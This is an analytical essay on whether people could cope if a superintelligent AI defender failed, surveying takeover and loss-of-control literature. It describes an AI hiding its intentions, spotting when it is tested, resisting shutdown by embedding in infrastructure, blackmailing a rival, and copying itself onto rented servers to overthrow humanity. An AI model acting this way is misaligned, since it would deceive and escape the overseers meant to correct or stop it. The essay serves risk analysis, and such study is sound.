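# Could Human Capacity Replace a Superintelligent Defender That Failed?

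## What is a superintelligent defender, and what would it mean to replace one?

A superintelligent defender is a hypothetical AI system that would protect humanity from threats to its survival, such as engineered diseases, asteroids and hostile AI. Writers on the long-term future have proposed building one since the early 2000s, mainly because they doubt that human institutions can hold off such threats indefinitely. But a defender could fail by breaking down, being captured by an enemy, or turning on the people it protects. How much people could then do for themselves depends on what the defender had been doing and how much of that protection they would still need.

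In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as any intellect that far exceeds the most gifted people in almost every domain, including original science, good judgement and social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community can do things that no single scientist can, but Bostrom thought it too loosely connected to count as one intellect. For example, nobody can have a conversation with it. His definition compares a superintelligence with individual people, but a human backup would consist of many people working together, so it is more useful here to define a superintelligence as an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, alone or together, at nearly all cognitive tasks. A defender is a superintelligence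 that humanity relies on for protection against existential threats.

"Existential" also has a technical sense. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts such outcomes into four classes. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but never reach the level of technology it could have, for example because it never recovers from a collapse. It may reach that level in a dismal and irreparable form, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects. A plague that killed most people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a horror but not an existential catastrophe, because the loss would not be permanent. Bostrom judged the chance of extinction from natural causes in any one century to be extremely small, since humanity has survived those hazards for hundreds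 of thousands of years. He thought most of the danger came from human activity, especially future technology. People who had studied the total risk for this century typically estimated it at 10 to 20 per cent, though he warned that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement.

### Where the proposal came from

Bostrom's 2003 paper already contains the core of the idea, in an argument about which technology should come first. He reasoned that if people can build a superintelligence at all, someone probably will eventually, so humanity has to take that risk whatever else happens. If superintelligence arrives before advanced nanotechnology (machines that assemble things atom by atom and could serve as terrible weapons), it can help people survive the nanotechnology. In the opposite order, people must survive nanotechnology unaided and then face superintelligence. He concluded that humanity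 runs the least total risk by building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

He also argued that we should expect a friendly superintelligence to stay friendly, because a mind that cares about people has no motive to turn itself into one that does not. This argument applies only to deliberate changes of goals, not to breakdown or sabotage.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, compares humanity to a person who never ages. Sooner or later an accident will still kill her, and to last a million years she would have to push her yearly risk of accident almost to zero. If humanity's risk of extinction is *p* every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A yearly risk of one in a thousand leaves about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of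 surviving a thousand years, and roughly one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk has to stay below about one in 1.4 million.

Yudkowsky did not think that human institutions had ever shown such competence. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades, but they had close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. His proposed solution was smarter-than-human intelligence, which he thought could close humanity's "window of vulnerability", though he also called it probably the most dangerous single risk.

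A superintelligent defender would need a good deal of power. It would head what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threats to its own existence and supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be one. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost invisible in daily life. All singletons can solve problems of global coordination, especially arms races.

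Bostrom acknowledged the drawback of a singleton. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it or intervene, and its people can leave. These remedies don't exist in a singleton, where "all the eggs are in one basket". He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce this risk. That is close to the idea of a backup, although he was thinking more of bad government than of a machine that stops working.

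The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the most concrete design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and returned to it the next year in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. Goertzel's Nanny would have "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". It would permanently block the Singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence, or delay it until people understood how to bring one about safely. Although Goertzel used the word "mildly", his 2011 essay put the Nanny about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which would surely make it a superintelligence in the sense above.

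He proposed giving it access to surveillance systems all over the world, command of a huge number of robots, and connections to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals would include keeping those goals fixed, preventing technologies that might interfere with its work, and helping to abolish disease and scarcity. It would avoid acts that a strong majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI, not to human beings.

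Goertzel rested the proposal on five premises:

- Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
- Small groups will be able to do more and more damage with less money and less skill.
- People will become less and less able to monitor technology and head off disasters.
- A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good Singularity.
- A permanent or very long freeze on new technology is undesirable.

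If Goertzel's claim about monitoring is right, it weakens the case for a human backup, because after the defender failed, people would again have to manage a world they had already found too hard to manage.

Critics mostly disputed the claim that a Nanny would be easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, an online reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making any superintelligence friendly. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger objection, that the Nanny would be the harder of the two to build, as wholly implausible. He argued that keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself raises deep theoretical puzzles, whereas the Nanny would hardly rewrite itself at all. He may be right, but he conceded that its builders could not specify its goals precisely, and that it might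 misread even the instruction to stay open to correction. He defended the project as better than the alternatives, never as free of risk, so the possibility of failure is part of his proposal.

### What the defender would do

The defender would try to stop a rogue AI before it was built. Goertzel compared the defender to a friendly, highly intelligent person who supervises a room full of chimpanzees and would notice a dangerous project long before they finished it. The defender could use its surveillance to find the computers and the code and stop the work. If a rival superintelligence were already running, the defender would have to beat it, and only a true singleton could be sure of winning.

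To protect people from a pathogen, the defender would first watch for anyone trying to make one. If an outbreak began anyway, it would identify the organism, design a vaccine or drug, and use its robots and factories to make and deliver doses. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives a reason to expect a fast response, since he thought a superintelligence would do research with superhuman efficiency and could eliminate disease altogether.

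Defending against asteroids doesn't require outwitting anyone. The defender would search the sky, calculate orbits decades ahead, and send a spacecraft to give any dangerous object a small push well before impact. People can already do some of this. Bostrom's 2013 paper lists asteroids among the small existential risks that humanity can reduce directly today. The defender would do the same kind of work as people, but earlier and more reliably.

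No superintelligent defender exists. The February *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described leading systems that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and could reliably finish some half-hour programming tasks. They still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture and had trouble recovering from basic errors in long jobs. By May, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 16 hours or more, though this looser test requires success only half the time. Sixteen hours is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Progress has been fast, but these systems are still some way from being able to guard the planet.

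### What people would have without it

Independent human capacity is whatever still works when the defender fails. It has three parts, and the most obvious is trained people: astronomers who can compute an orbit, doctors and virologists who can run an epidemic response, engineers who can run a power grid by hand. They must be able to do the work themselves, because someone who has spent a career approving the defender's recommendations may know a field's vocabulary without being able to practise it.

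People need equipment, and institutions with the authority and money to use it. These count only if they work with the defender disconnected. A vaccine factory counts if its own staff can operate it, but not if the defender was its control system. Goertzel's Nanny would be linked to factories, vehicles and buildings, so much of the world's machinery would fail this test unless somebody designed it to run without the Nanny. Stores of food, fuel and medicine count too. Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions reserves and resilience as an indirect way to reduce existential risk, because they raise the odds of survival in many kinds of disaster.

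The remaining part is a fallback AI, a system under human control that is less capable than the defender, separate from it, and available to people if it fails. Including it makes the question fairer, since people facing a new virus would choose to use computers. It also complicates designs like Goertzel's. A Nanny with a mandate to prevent technologies that might interfere with its work could well classify a capable fallback AI as one of them, so its builders would have to write in an exception.

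### Three standards of success

"Could people replace the defender?" is ambiguous, and a good deal of disagreement may come from reading it in different ways.

*Full replacement* means that people protect against the same threats as well as the defender did, for as long as necessary. This is the most natural meaning of "replace". The standard is very hard to meet in the case of Yudkowsky's unaging person, because over very long periods even a slightly worse defence makes disaster nearly certain.

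*Holding out* means surviving until the defender works again or people have built another. It makes sense only when the failure leaves no superintelligent enemy at large. An outage is the time between such a failure and the restoration of a defender. A yearly extinction risk of one in a thousand makes extinction almost certain over ten thousand years, but leaves a 98 per cent chance of surviving a twenty-year outage. People who could not guard the world for a million years might therefore manage it for twenty, although the yearly risk could be far higher just after a defender failed, particularly if dangerous technology had spread under its protection.

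*Recovery* is a still weaker form of success, in which civilisation collapses but enough people survive, with enough knowledge, to rebuild it. Bostrom quotes a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit that explains why this should count as success. Parfit considered peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the step from 99 per cent to 100 is a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99 per cent, because it takes away the whole of the future. On that view, recovery prevents the worst of the harm, even though it comes too late for most of the people alive at the time.

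Sceptics doubt that people could meet any of these standards against a threat that takes a superintelligence to stop. Not every threat requires one, and a hypothetical case shows how much the standards can differ.

Suppose that a software fault stops the defender and engineers need fifteen years to restore it. In the fourth year, an observatory finds an asteroid 200 metres across that will hit Earth in the tenth. It is big enough to wreck a region but far too small to end the species. A working defender would have found it long before. By a rough straight-line estimate, shifting the asteroid's arrival point by one Earth radius (about 6,400 kilometres) requires changing its speed by one centimetre per second if the push comes twenty years before impact. People need until the seventh year to build and launch a spacecraft, and with three years left the same shift requires nearly seven centimetres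 per second. Their push is too weak, but they have had time to predict where the asteroid will hit and evacuate the area, so it destroys several empty cities. The engineers restore the defender five years later.

The backup met the standard of holding out but not that of full replacement, since the defender would have saved the cities. It would have fallen short of full replacement even if the push had worked, because a defence that depends on one hurried launch gives less protection than the defender did.

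## How could the defender fail, and how much time would each failure leave?

In the asteroid example, the defender failed in circumstances that made it easier to manage without. The software fault was obvious, no enemy had caused it, and the asteroid was still years away. Other failures would be much harder to manage, because people might then face a superintelligent enemy, have only hours to respond, or not know that anything had gone wrong.

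### Six ways to fail

The defender could turn on the people it protects, even without malice, if its builders described its goals badly. A defender that started with the right goals could also lose them by accident. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the decay of a single atom could flip a bit in the stored description of the AI's goal.

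If the defender turned on people, they would have almost no time to respond. Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a short window after a capable AI escapes, while it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet spread. A defender built like Goertzel's Nanny would already have robots, factories and worldwide surveillance when it turned, so there would be no such window. People probably wouldn't see it coming either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises the possibility that a superintelligence would hide its existence until it was too late to switch it off. A trusted defender would only have to hide its intentions. Bengio and colleagues report that current models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Those models are far weaker than a defender, but a superintelligence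 would probably be no easier to test.

Someone could also capture the defender. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that human misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended, and a captured defender might work perfectly for its captors. Human captors would presumably also want to stop asteroids and plagues, so much of the protection could continue. But people would lose control over their future, and the paper notes that this loss could become permanent without any sudden disaster. People might still be able to resist for years, although the captors would spend those years making it harder. If the capture happened through a quiet change to the defender's instructions rather than a visible coup, people might never notice it.

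An attacker could also defeat the defender. Turchin and Denkenberger think researchers have neglected war between superintelligent AIs because most expect one AI to pull far ahead of the rest. An attacker in a stronger position could win without being more intelligent. In their example, an unfriendly AI blackmails a friendly one by threatening to release a virus that would kill everyone. The threat gives the unfriendly AI leverage because the friendly one cares about people.

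If an attacker defeated the defender, people would have as long as the fight lasted to respond. They would almost certainly notice a shooting war, which might devastate the whole surface of the Earth, but a cyberwar could be over before anyone understood it. Afterwards, people would normally face the AI that had won. They would face no superintelligent adversary if the two AIs destroyed each other, or if the attacker was a human government that bombed the defender's computers.

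If the defender just stopped, everything it controlled would stop with it. Turchin and Denkenberger's examples are critical infrastructure, brain implants and protection against other AIs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes what might follow in a fully automated world. People would no longer understand the technology around them and could not run or maintain the robot factories. They would have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive state and during violent conflict. The paper leaves open whether this would threaten humanity's existence, because that depends on the state of the world when the AI stops.

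Everyone would notice if the defender stopped completely, but the time they had to respond would depend on what it had been doing. People would have days or weeks if it ran the water and food supply, but might have decades before they needed it if it only guarded against rare threats. Some of its machines might also keep operating after it stopped. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that military drones without central supervision could start wars.

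A gradual decline in the defender would be harder to notice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists several ways an AI system can drift from what its owners want. The system may score well on what they measure without doing what they intended, and it may get worse as the world becomes less like the conditions it was trained in, particularly when feedback is slow. A defender against rare catastrophes gets very slow feedback. Its owners could ask other AIs to audit it, but models with similar designs tend to share blind spots.

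If the defender degrades, people may have decades to act but learn little from its record about whether they need to. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious threat arises every ten years on average, and that a degraded defender misses one in five. Its first miss then comes after fifty years on average, and the chance that it misses nothing in twenty years is *e*^(−0.4), or about two in three. A sound defender would also miss nothing, so twenty years without a miss would be only weak evidence that the defender is sound.

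Finally, people could withdraw the defender because they had found a flaw in it or no longer wanted to live under it. If they planned the withdrawal, they could take as long as they chose, handing over one job at a time and checking that human staff could do it. An urgent withdrawal would leave them almost no time. In either case they could switch the defender back on in an emergency, but if they had stopped trusting it, doing so might be more dangerous than the emergency itself.

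Replacing a failed defender assumes that it will let people shut it down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence could embed itself so deeply in power grids, finance and communications that shutting it down would disrupt the whole society, and that it would foresee the attempt and prepare for it. The argument concerns a superintelligence that already threatens people. A loyal defender would have no reason to resist, but it might be just as deeply embedded, so shutting it down could still cause great damage.

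| Failure | Is a superintelligent adversary at work afterwards? | Time to act | Would people know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender turns on people | Yes, the defender | Probably almost none | Probably not until too late |
| Someone captures it | Yes, the defender under its captors | Hours to years | At once after an open coup, perhaps never after a secret one |
| An attacker defeats it | Usually, the victor | As long as the fight lasts | Yes in a shooting war, perhaps not in a cyberwar |
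| It stops | No, unless a rival is waiting | Days to decades, depending on what it ran | Yes |
| It degrades unnoticed | No | Perhaps decades | No, until a threat gets through |
| People withdraw it | No, if it accepts the decision | As long as they choose, or very little in an emergency | Yes |

### Hostile and non-hostile failure

The presence of an adversary is a more basic difference between these failures than time or knowledge, because it affects both. A superintelligent adversary can hide what it is doing, act faster than people can respond, and look for the human backup and destroy it. An asteroid or a power cut can be just as deadly, but it won't adapt to people's countermeasures. An adversary doesn't always leave less time, though. A human faction that captured the defender might take years to consolidate its power, while an accidental software fault could cut off the water supply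 in an afternoon.

A hostile failure leaves a superintelligent adversary at work, either the defender itself or a rival that beat or captured it. In a non-hostile failure, the defender stops or degrades, or people withdraw it, and there is no such adversary.

A failure counts as hostile here if a superintelligence, or whatever it left behind, actively prevents people from defending themselves, even if it doesn't hate them. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that has no interest in humanity and moves its activities into space. Before leaving, it would probably set up something to stop humans from building another AI that could threaten it. Life on Earth might go on much as before, and people might at first think their defender had just left. But they could not build a replacement, and they might not be allowed the AI they needed to control synthetic biology or the spacecraft they needed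 to deflect asteroids.

The division is harder to apply when a defender stops while a rival is waiting. Suppose the defender has been suppressing a second superintelligence, which survives as a dormant copy on computers nobody knows about. A software fault stops the defender. For some weeks nothing acts against people, and the failure looks non-hostile. Then the rival starts up and begins to take over computers and factories, so people now face a hostile failure even though the original fault was an accident.

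They escape only if the repair is finished before the rival emerges. Suppose that repairing the defender takes *R* years on average, that the rival takes *H* years on average to emerge, and that each event has the same chance of happening every year until it happens. The chance that the repair comes first is then *H*/(*R* + *H*). If the repair takes fifteen years on average, as long as it took in the asteroid example, and the rival takes five, the engineers finish first in one case out of four. If they can cut the average repair to one year, they finish first in five cases out of six.

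A rival could also emerge after the defender stops. One of the defender's main jobs is to prevent other people from building dangerous AI, and they could start again as soon as it stops watching. A long outage is therefore likely to become more dangerous with time, even if there were no adversaries when it began. If a rival caused the outage, engineers could mistake it for a bug and spend their first days looking for the bug while an attack was under way.

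### How this compares with loss of control

Gruetzemacher's framework, which covers what governments should do once AI has escaped control, partly overlaps with this division. He takes his definition of a loss-of-control scenario from Bengio and colleagues: one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is impossible, humanity could go extinct, or it could survive indefinitely but be marginal or live in some dystopia.

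Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally undermines human control. Accidental cases arise from interactions among people and AI systems. For example, people may depend on AI for so long that they lose basic skills or can no longer agree to switch it off, or many AI systems may interact too fast for anyone to supervise. He doesn't divide the impossible cases this way because they can only be prevented, which leaves no response to plan. He thinks preparation could make containment possible in some of these cases, which would make them extremely costly instead of impossible.

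A defender that turns on people fits the framework well. Gruetzemacher rates adversarial AI by its strategic capability and by how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. A rogue defender would rank at the top on both, so it could easily be one of the impossible cases. A rival AI that defeats or captures the defender also fits, because the rival is then the system that nobody controls.

Capture by human beings doesn't count as loss of control, because someone still controls the defender. A defender that has stopped running doesn't count either, however much harm its absence does, because it isn't operating at all. One that has become worse at detecting plagues without anyone noticing may still obey every order. Deliberate withdrawal is almost the opposite of loss of control, although the framework does cover people who want to withdraw an AI and find that they can't.

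So the framework covers most of the hostile failures and only the edges of the non-hostile ones. "Accidental" does not mean the same as "non-hostile", because a swarm of AI systems competing for electricity might cause a disaster that no system intended while the defender continued to work. Gruetzemacher also notes that such accidents can look like deliberate attacks. His paper does not cover how to detect an incident or verify what kind it is, which he acknowledges as a limitation. This limitation matters here because people who mistook a hostile failure for an accident might restart the systems that the adversary needed.

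### Which failures are likely?

Nobody has data on how often superintelligences fail, so the available arguments are about what could make one stop or keep it running.

Turchin and Denkenberger list many reasons why the defender might stop. A self-improving AI could introduce a bug each time it rewrote its code, and it could lose control of its surroundings while it restarted. It could alter its own measure of success to give itself a perfect score for doing nothing. They cite Eurisko, an early self-improving program, which had trouble with a rule that did something similar. The AI might also conclude that its goals were arbitrary and see no reason to continue.

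Alan Turing proved that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Turchin and Denkenberger also cite this result, known as the halting problem, to argue that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt, which is too strong. Engineers can still prove that a particular program will or won't halt, especially if they designed it with that in mind. The theorem does not show that a defender is likely to stop, and Turchin and Denkenberger call late-stage halting a low-probability event, without giving a number.

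*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) gives reasons to expect much greater stability. It argues that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals almost indefinitely, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An AI can store digital copies of its goals in many places, compare them, and correct any that have changed. With enough copies, random damage almost never alters the majority.

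Their claim is about what is feasible, so it doesn't show that the first defender would be built this well. Error correction also preserves whatever is in the original, so if the builders got the defender's goals slightly wrong, it would preserve that mistake too.

If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, making the defender more reliable would make hostile failures a larger share of the remaining risk, and those are the failures in which a human backup would be least able to help. Copies, error correction and careful testing work best against random faults, which mostly cause non-hostile failures. They do much less against an intelligent enemy, who will look for whatever the engineers overlooked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defender has a 4 per cent chance per century of a non-hostile failure and a 1 per cent chance of a hostile one, and that engineers remove nine tenths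 of the non-hostile risk but none of the hostile risk. The total falls from 5 per cent to 1.4 per cent, but the hostile share rises from one in five to about seven in ten.

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a less centralised AI, built more like the internet, would resist bugs better but would be more prone to war between its parts. In that design, protecting against non-hostile failure would directly increase the risk of hostile failure.

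The engineers' work would reduce the hostile risk somewhat too, which weakens this argument. Some hostile failures begin as random faults, such as the flipped bit in the defender's goals, and error correction would prevent that flip just as it prevents a crash. Good security would also make capture harder. The remaining mix of failures would therefore be less lopsided than in the example.

Copies also don't protect against a flaw they all share. If three independent copies each have a one in a hundred chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three fail that year is one in a million. But suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance each year that a hidden design flaw stops them all. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, and adding more copies barely reduces it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault disables both a system and its backup.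 Turchin and Denkenberger raise this possibility when they describe "sleeping" bugs that the first programmers leave behind and that appear only much later. Copies also don't help against gradual degradation if they all have the same out-of-date picture of the world.

The argument doesn't apply to deliberate withdrawal. Better hardware won't make withdrawal rare, because it depends on what people discover about the defender and whether they still want it. Fixing the defender's goals more firmly makes it less likely to drift, but may make it more likely to treat a shutdown as an obstacle to those goals. An attempt at withdrawal becomes a hostile failure if the defender resists. If engineers keep it willing to be switched off, withdrawal remains possible, and people will probably need to be ready for it more often than for a random breakdown.

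## Why do sceptics say a human backup would be useless?

Sceptics about a human backup start from a simple thought. People would build a superintelligent defender because they couldn't protect themselves without one, so they can hardly expect to manage once it has failed. The full argument combines claims from several writers, most of whom were asking whether humanity could survive a hostile AI, not whether it should keep a backup. It runs as follows:

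1. Humanity needs a defender because some threats exceed what unaided people can counter.
2. When the defender fails, either people face those threats without it or the defender itself becomes the threat.
3. Neither numbers nor preparation can close the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between a threat and those who must counter it.
4. So preserved human skill would change the outcome in almost no case, and money spent on it buys little.

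### Why people would need the defender

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) sets six tests for whether a superintelligence could properly hold a limited role in government, such as monitoring existential risks. One is subsidiarity, the principle that authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. People may therefore hand a job to the superintelligence only if lower levels of government have demonstrably been unable to do it. So a society that had applied this test honestly would know from experience that it couldn't do the defender's work itself.

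Rost also requires that the rest of the system keep functioning if the superintelligence fails or people have to switch it off. He thinks institutional design may be able to achieve this, but a sceptic will see a contradiction, because a society can't show that it is incapable of a job and also plan to do that job itself. The two requirements are compatible only if "keep functioning" means that parliaments, courts and hospitals might carry on after the defender failed, even though nobody could stop the next threat.

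The threats would still exist when the defender failed, and its success might have left people more exposed to some of them. Suppose it had protected people from hostile AI by restricting advanced AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a world with that restriction as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase borrowed from Carl Shulman. A single AI that hacked into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more computers. From outside, this might look like people running a finance business. A working defender would presumably notice, but after it failed, people would have to detect the AI themselves.

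### Why people would lose to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that humanity would lose such a contest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose". Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI. As Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. More horses or better riding wouldn't save the regiment, because the army's weapons come from sciences the cavalry has never heard of.

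Part of their case is about speed. Modern transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, according to MIRI. An AI wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because a machine might need a great many switches to do what one neuron does. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster. Even at a thousand times human speed, an AI would have the equivalent of nineteen years to plan its next move if a government took a week to agree on its response.

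An AI could also copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The copies would all pursue the same goal and never need to rest. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that even an AI with the ability of a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity.

The sceptics predict that the AI would win, but they don't claim to know how. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a powerful chess program, will beat a human player, even though nobody can predict its moves. The sceptics call the result an "easy call" and the method a "hard call". A superintelligence might use science that people have not yet discovered, which would make its method impossible for them to foresee.

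People prepare a human backup by listing what might go wrong, then training staff and storing equipment for each item on the list. They can practise running a power grid by hand because they can imagine an attack on its control system, but they can't practise against a weapon nobody has imagined. An intelligent adversary that knew the list would choose something that wasn't on it.

The chess comparison shows that people could lose to a superintelligence without knowing how, more than it shows that they would lose. People are confident that Stockfish would win because it has a long record of games against humans, but no superintelligence has ever fought humanity. Chess players also start with the same pieces, whereas humanity and a superintelligence might not start with equal resources. Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power, and the next section tests that objection against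 the evidence.

Sceptics also doubt that preparation would help. Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Adler explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers' tests can only approximate the conditions the craft will meet in the Martian atmosphere. Drills for a human backup would have the same limitation. Trainers could test a response team against human opponents or a weaker AI, but the team's first encounter with a superintelligence would be a real emergency. If the defender turned on people, it would probably have watched all their drills.

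People might try to prepare by improving themselves. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares support efforts to raise human intelligence but call the hope of keeping up with AI "doomed". They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when the Model T appeared. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before the car or around the same time. Better connections between brains and computers would not solve the problem either, because an AI could use the same connections thousands of times faster and control far more machines at once. They still hope that smarter people could help find a way to avoid having to compete with AI.

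Rost's paper suggests why adding more people might not help. The overseers of an institution such as a central bank can read its minutes, question its governor and replace him, and if one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But all of them depend on the overseers' ability to judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost argues that when a superintelligence is far more capable than its overseers, the checks stop being independent and fail together.

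If ten inspectors each have an even and independent chance of spotting a hidden attack, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand times. But if the attack relies on something no human can understand, ten inspectors are no more likely to spot it than one.

These views are common among people who work on AI risk. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, says AI safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence could dominate the world, although they disagree more about whether it would cause extinction. Their agreement is weak evidence, because people who think AI could never overpower humanity have less reason to become AI safety advocates. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon imagined an AI as far above people as people are above ants, and thought that whoever had it would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else.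 Few people would dispute the result if the gap were that wide, but Karnofsky's argument matters because it doesn't require such a gap.

### How human-level AI could win by numbers

Karnofsky assumes that each AI has roughly the abilities of a human working remotely from a computer, and he asks how many such AIs there would be.

Developers spend an enormous amount of computation on training an AI, which means creating it, and much less on running it afterwards. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need, and assumes that such AI arrives around 2036. Training takes 10^30 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation that went into training would therefore run a single copy for

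10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 32 million seconds, so 10^16 seconds is enough to run one copy for roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. Once training finished, with as much computing power as it took, the developers could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

Karnofsky notes that this many copies would be over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population of about five billion. The copies also don't sleep, so if each worked 168 hours a week at human speed, 300 million of them would work as many hours as about 1.26 billion people working 40 hours a week.

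The number of copies depends on how much computation training takes compared with running a copy, and nobody knows what that ratio will be. If running a copy took ten times as much computation and training took the same, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. That is still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher figure than his.

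He also treats the figure as a starting point. The AIs could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. Their number might soon reach billions.

Karnofsky thinks the AIs would find somewhere safe to operate if people tried to unplug their servers. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. He agrees that unplugging servers would make things harder for the AIs, since most of their computers might be in a few places that people could attack or shut down. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in civil wars and revolutions people start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to win together. Having many AIs under different owners wouldn't protect people if the AIs worked together against them.

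In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs have to acquire a secure base. A defender that turned on people would already have one, so its takeover might be easier. Kraus suggests making a takeover harder by preventing an AI from stealing a copy of itself, securing biological laboratories, and using simpler AI systems to monitor its messages. These measures could slow a rival that began with very little, but they would do much less against a defender that ran the security system.

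But Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. His calculation estimates how strong they would be, not how likely they are to attack. The same calculation would give people the advantage if the AI copies worked for them. Its relevance to a human backup therefore depends partly on whether people could trust a fallback AI, which a later section considers.

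### Where the argument goes wrong

The opening premise, that people need a defender against this threat, is easy to accept because it is ambiguous. It can mean that people can't counter the threat at all, or that the defender would counter it better. Only the first meaning supports the conclusion that a human backup would be useless.

Central banks show the difference between doing a job badly and being unable to do it. Rost explains that democracies give control of monetary policy to independent experts because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. A parliament that had to set interest rates again might do it badly, but it would still be able to set them. Likewise, if a defender that tracked asteroids failed, people would still have some asteroid defence, though a worse one.

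A society that followed Rost's subsidiarity test would avoid this problem, but Rost doubts that the limits would last. Because the superintelligence would be better than any human institution at every task, people would face constant pressure to give it more tasks. After a few decades it might be doing hundreds of jobs, only a handful of which were ever beyond human ability. The premise that *some* threats exceed what people can counter would still be true, but it would not imply that most of the threats people faced after a failure were of this kind.

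The premise about what happens when the defender fails also describes hostile failures much better than non-hostile ones, in which a threat still has to arise before it can harm anyone. Suppose that threats only a superintelligence could stop arise once every fifty years on average, and that an outage lasts fifteen years. The chance that none arises during the outage is *e*^(−0.3), or about three in four. If they arise every five years, the chance falls to *e*^(−3), or about one in twenty. The sceptic would be right about most outages only in the second case, so the premise depends on how often such threats arise, which the argument doesn't specify.

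The reasons for thinking that people would lose also do not apply to every threat. Speed, copying and unforeseeable strategies matter when people face an opponent, but an asteroid or a broken water system is not an opponent. People might fail to cope with those threats too, but a sceptic would have to show this from the facts about each one.

The conclusion that human skill matters in "almost no case" requires a further claim about how likely each kind of failure is. Let *h* be the share of failures that are hostile, and let *q* be the chance that a backup changes the outcome of a non-hostile failure. The premises don't include a value for either number. If a backup never helps in a hostile failure, it changes the outcome in (1 − *h*) × *q* of all failures. If *h* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.1, that is one failure in 200, and the sceptic is right. If *h* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5, it is about one in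 three.

### The sceptic's best reply

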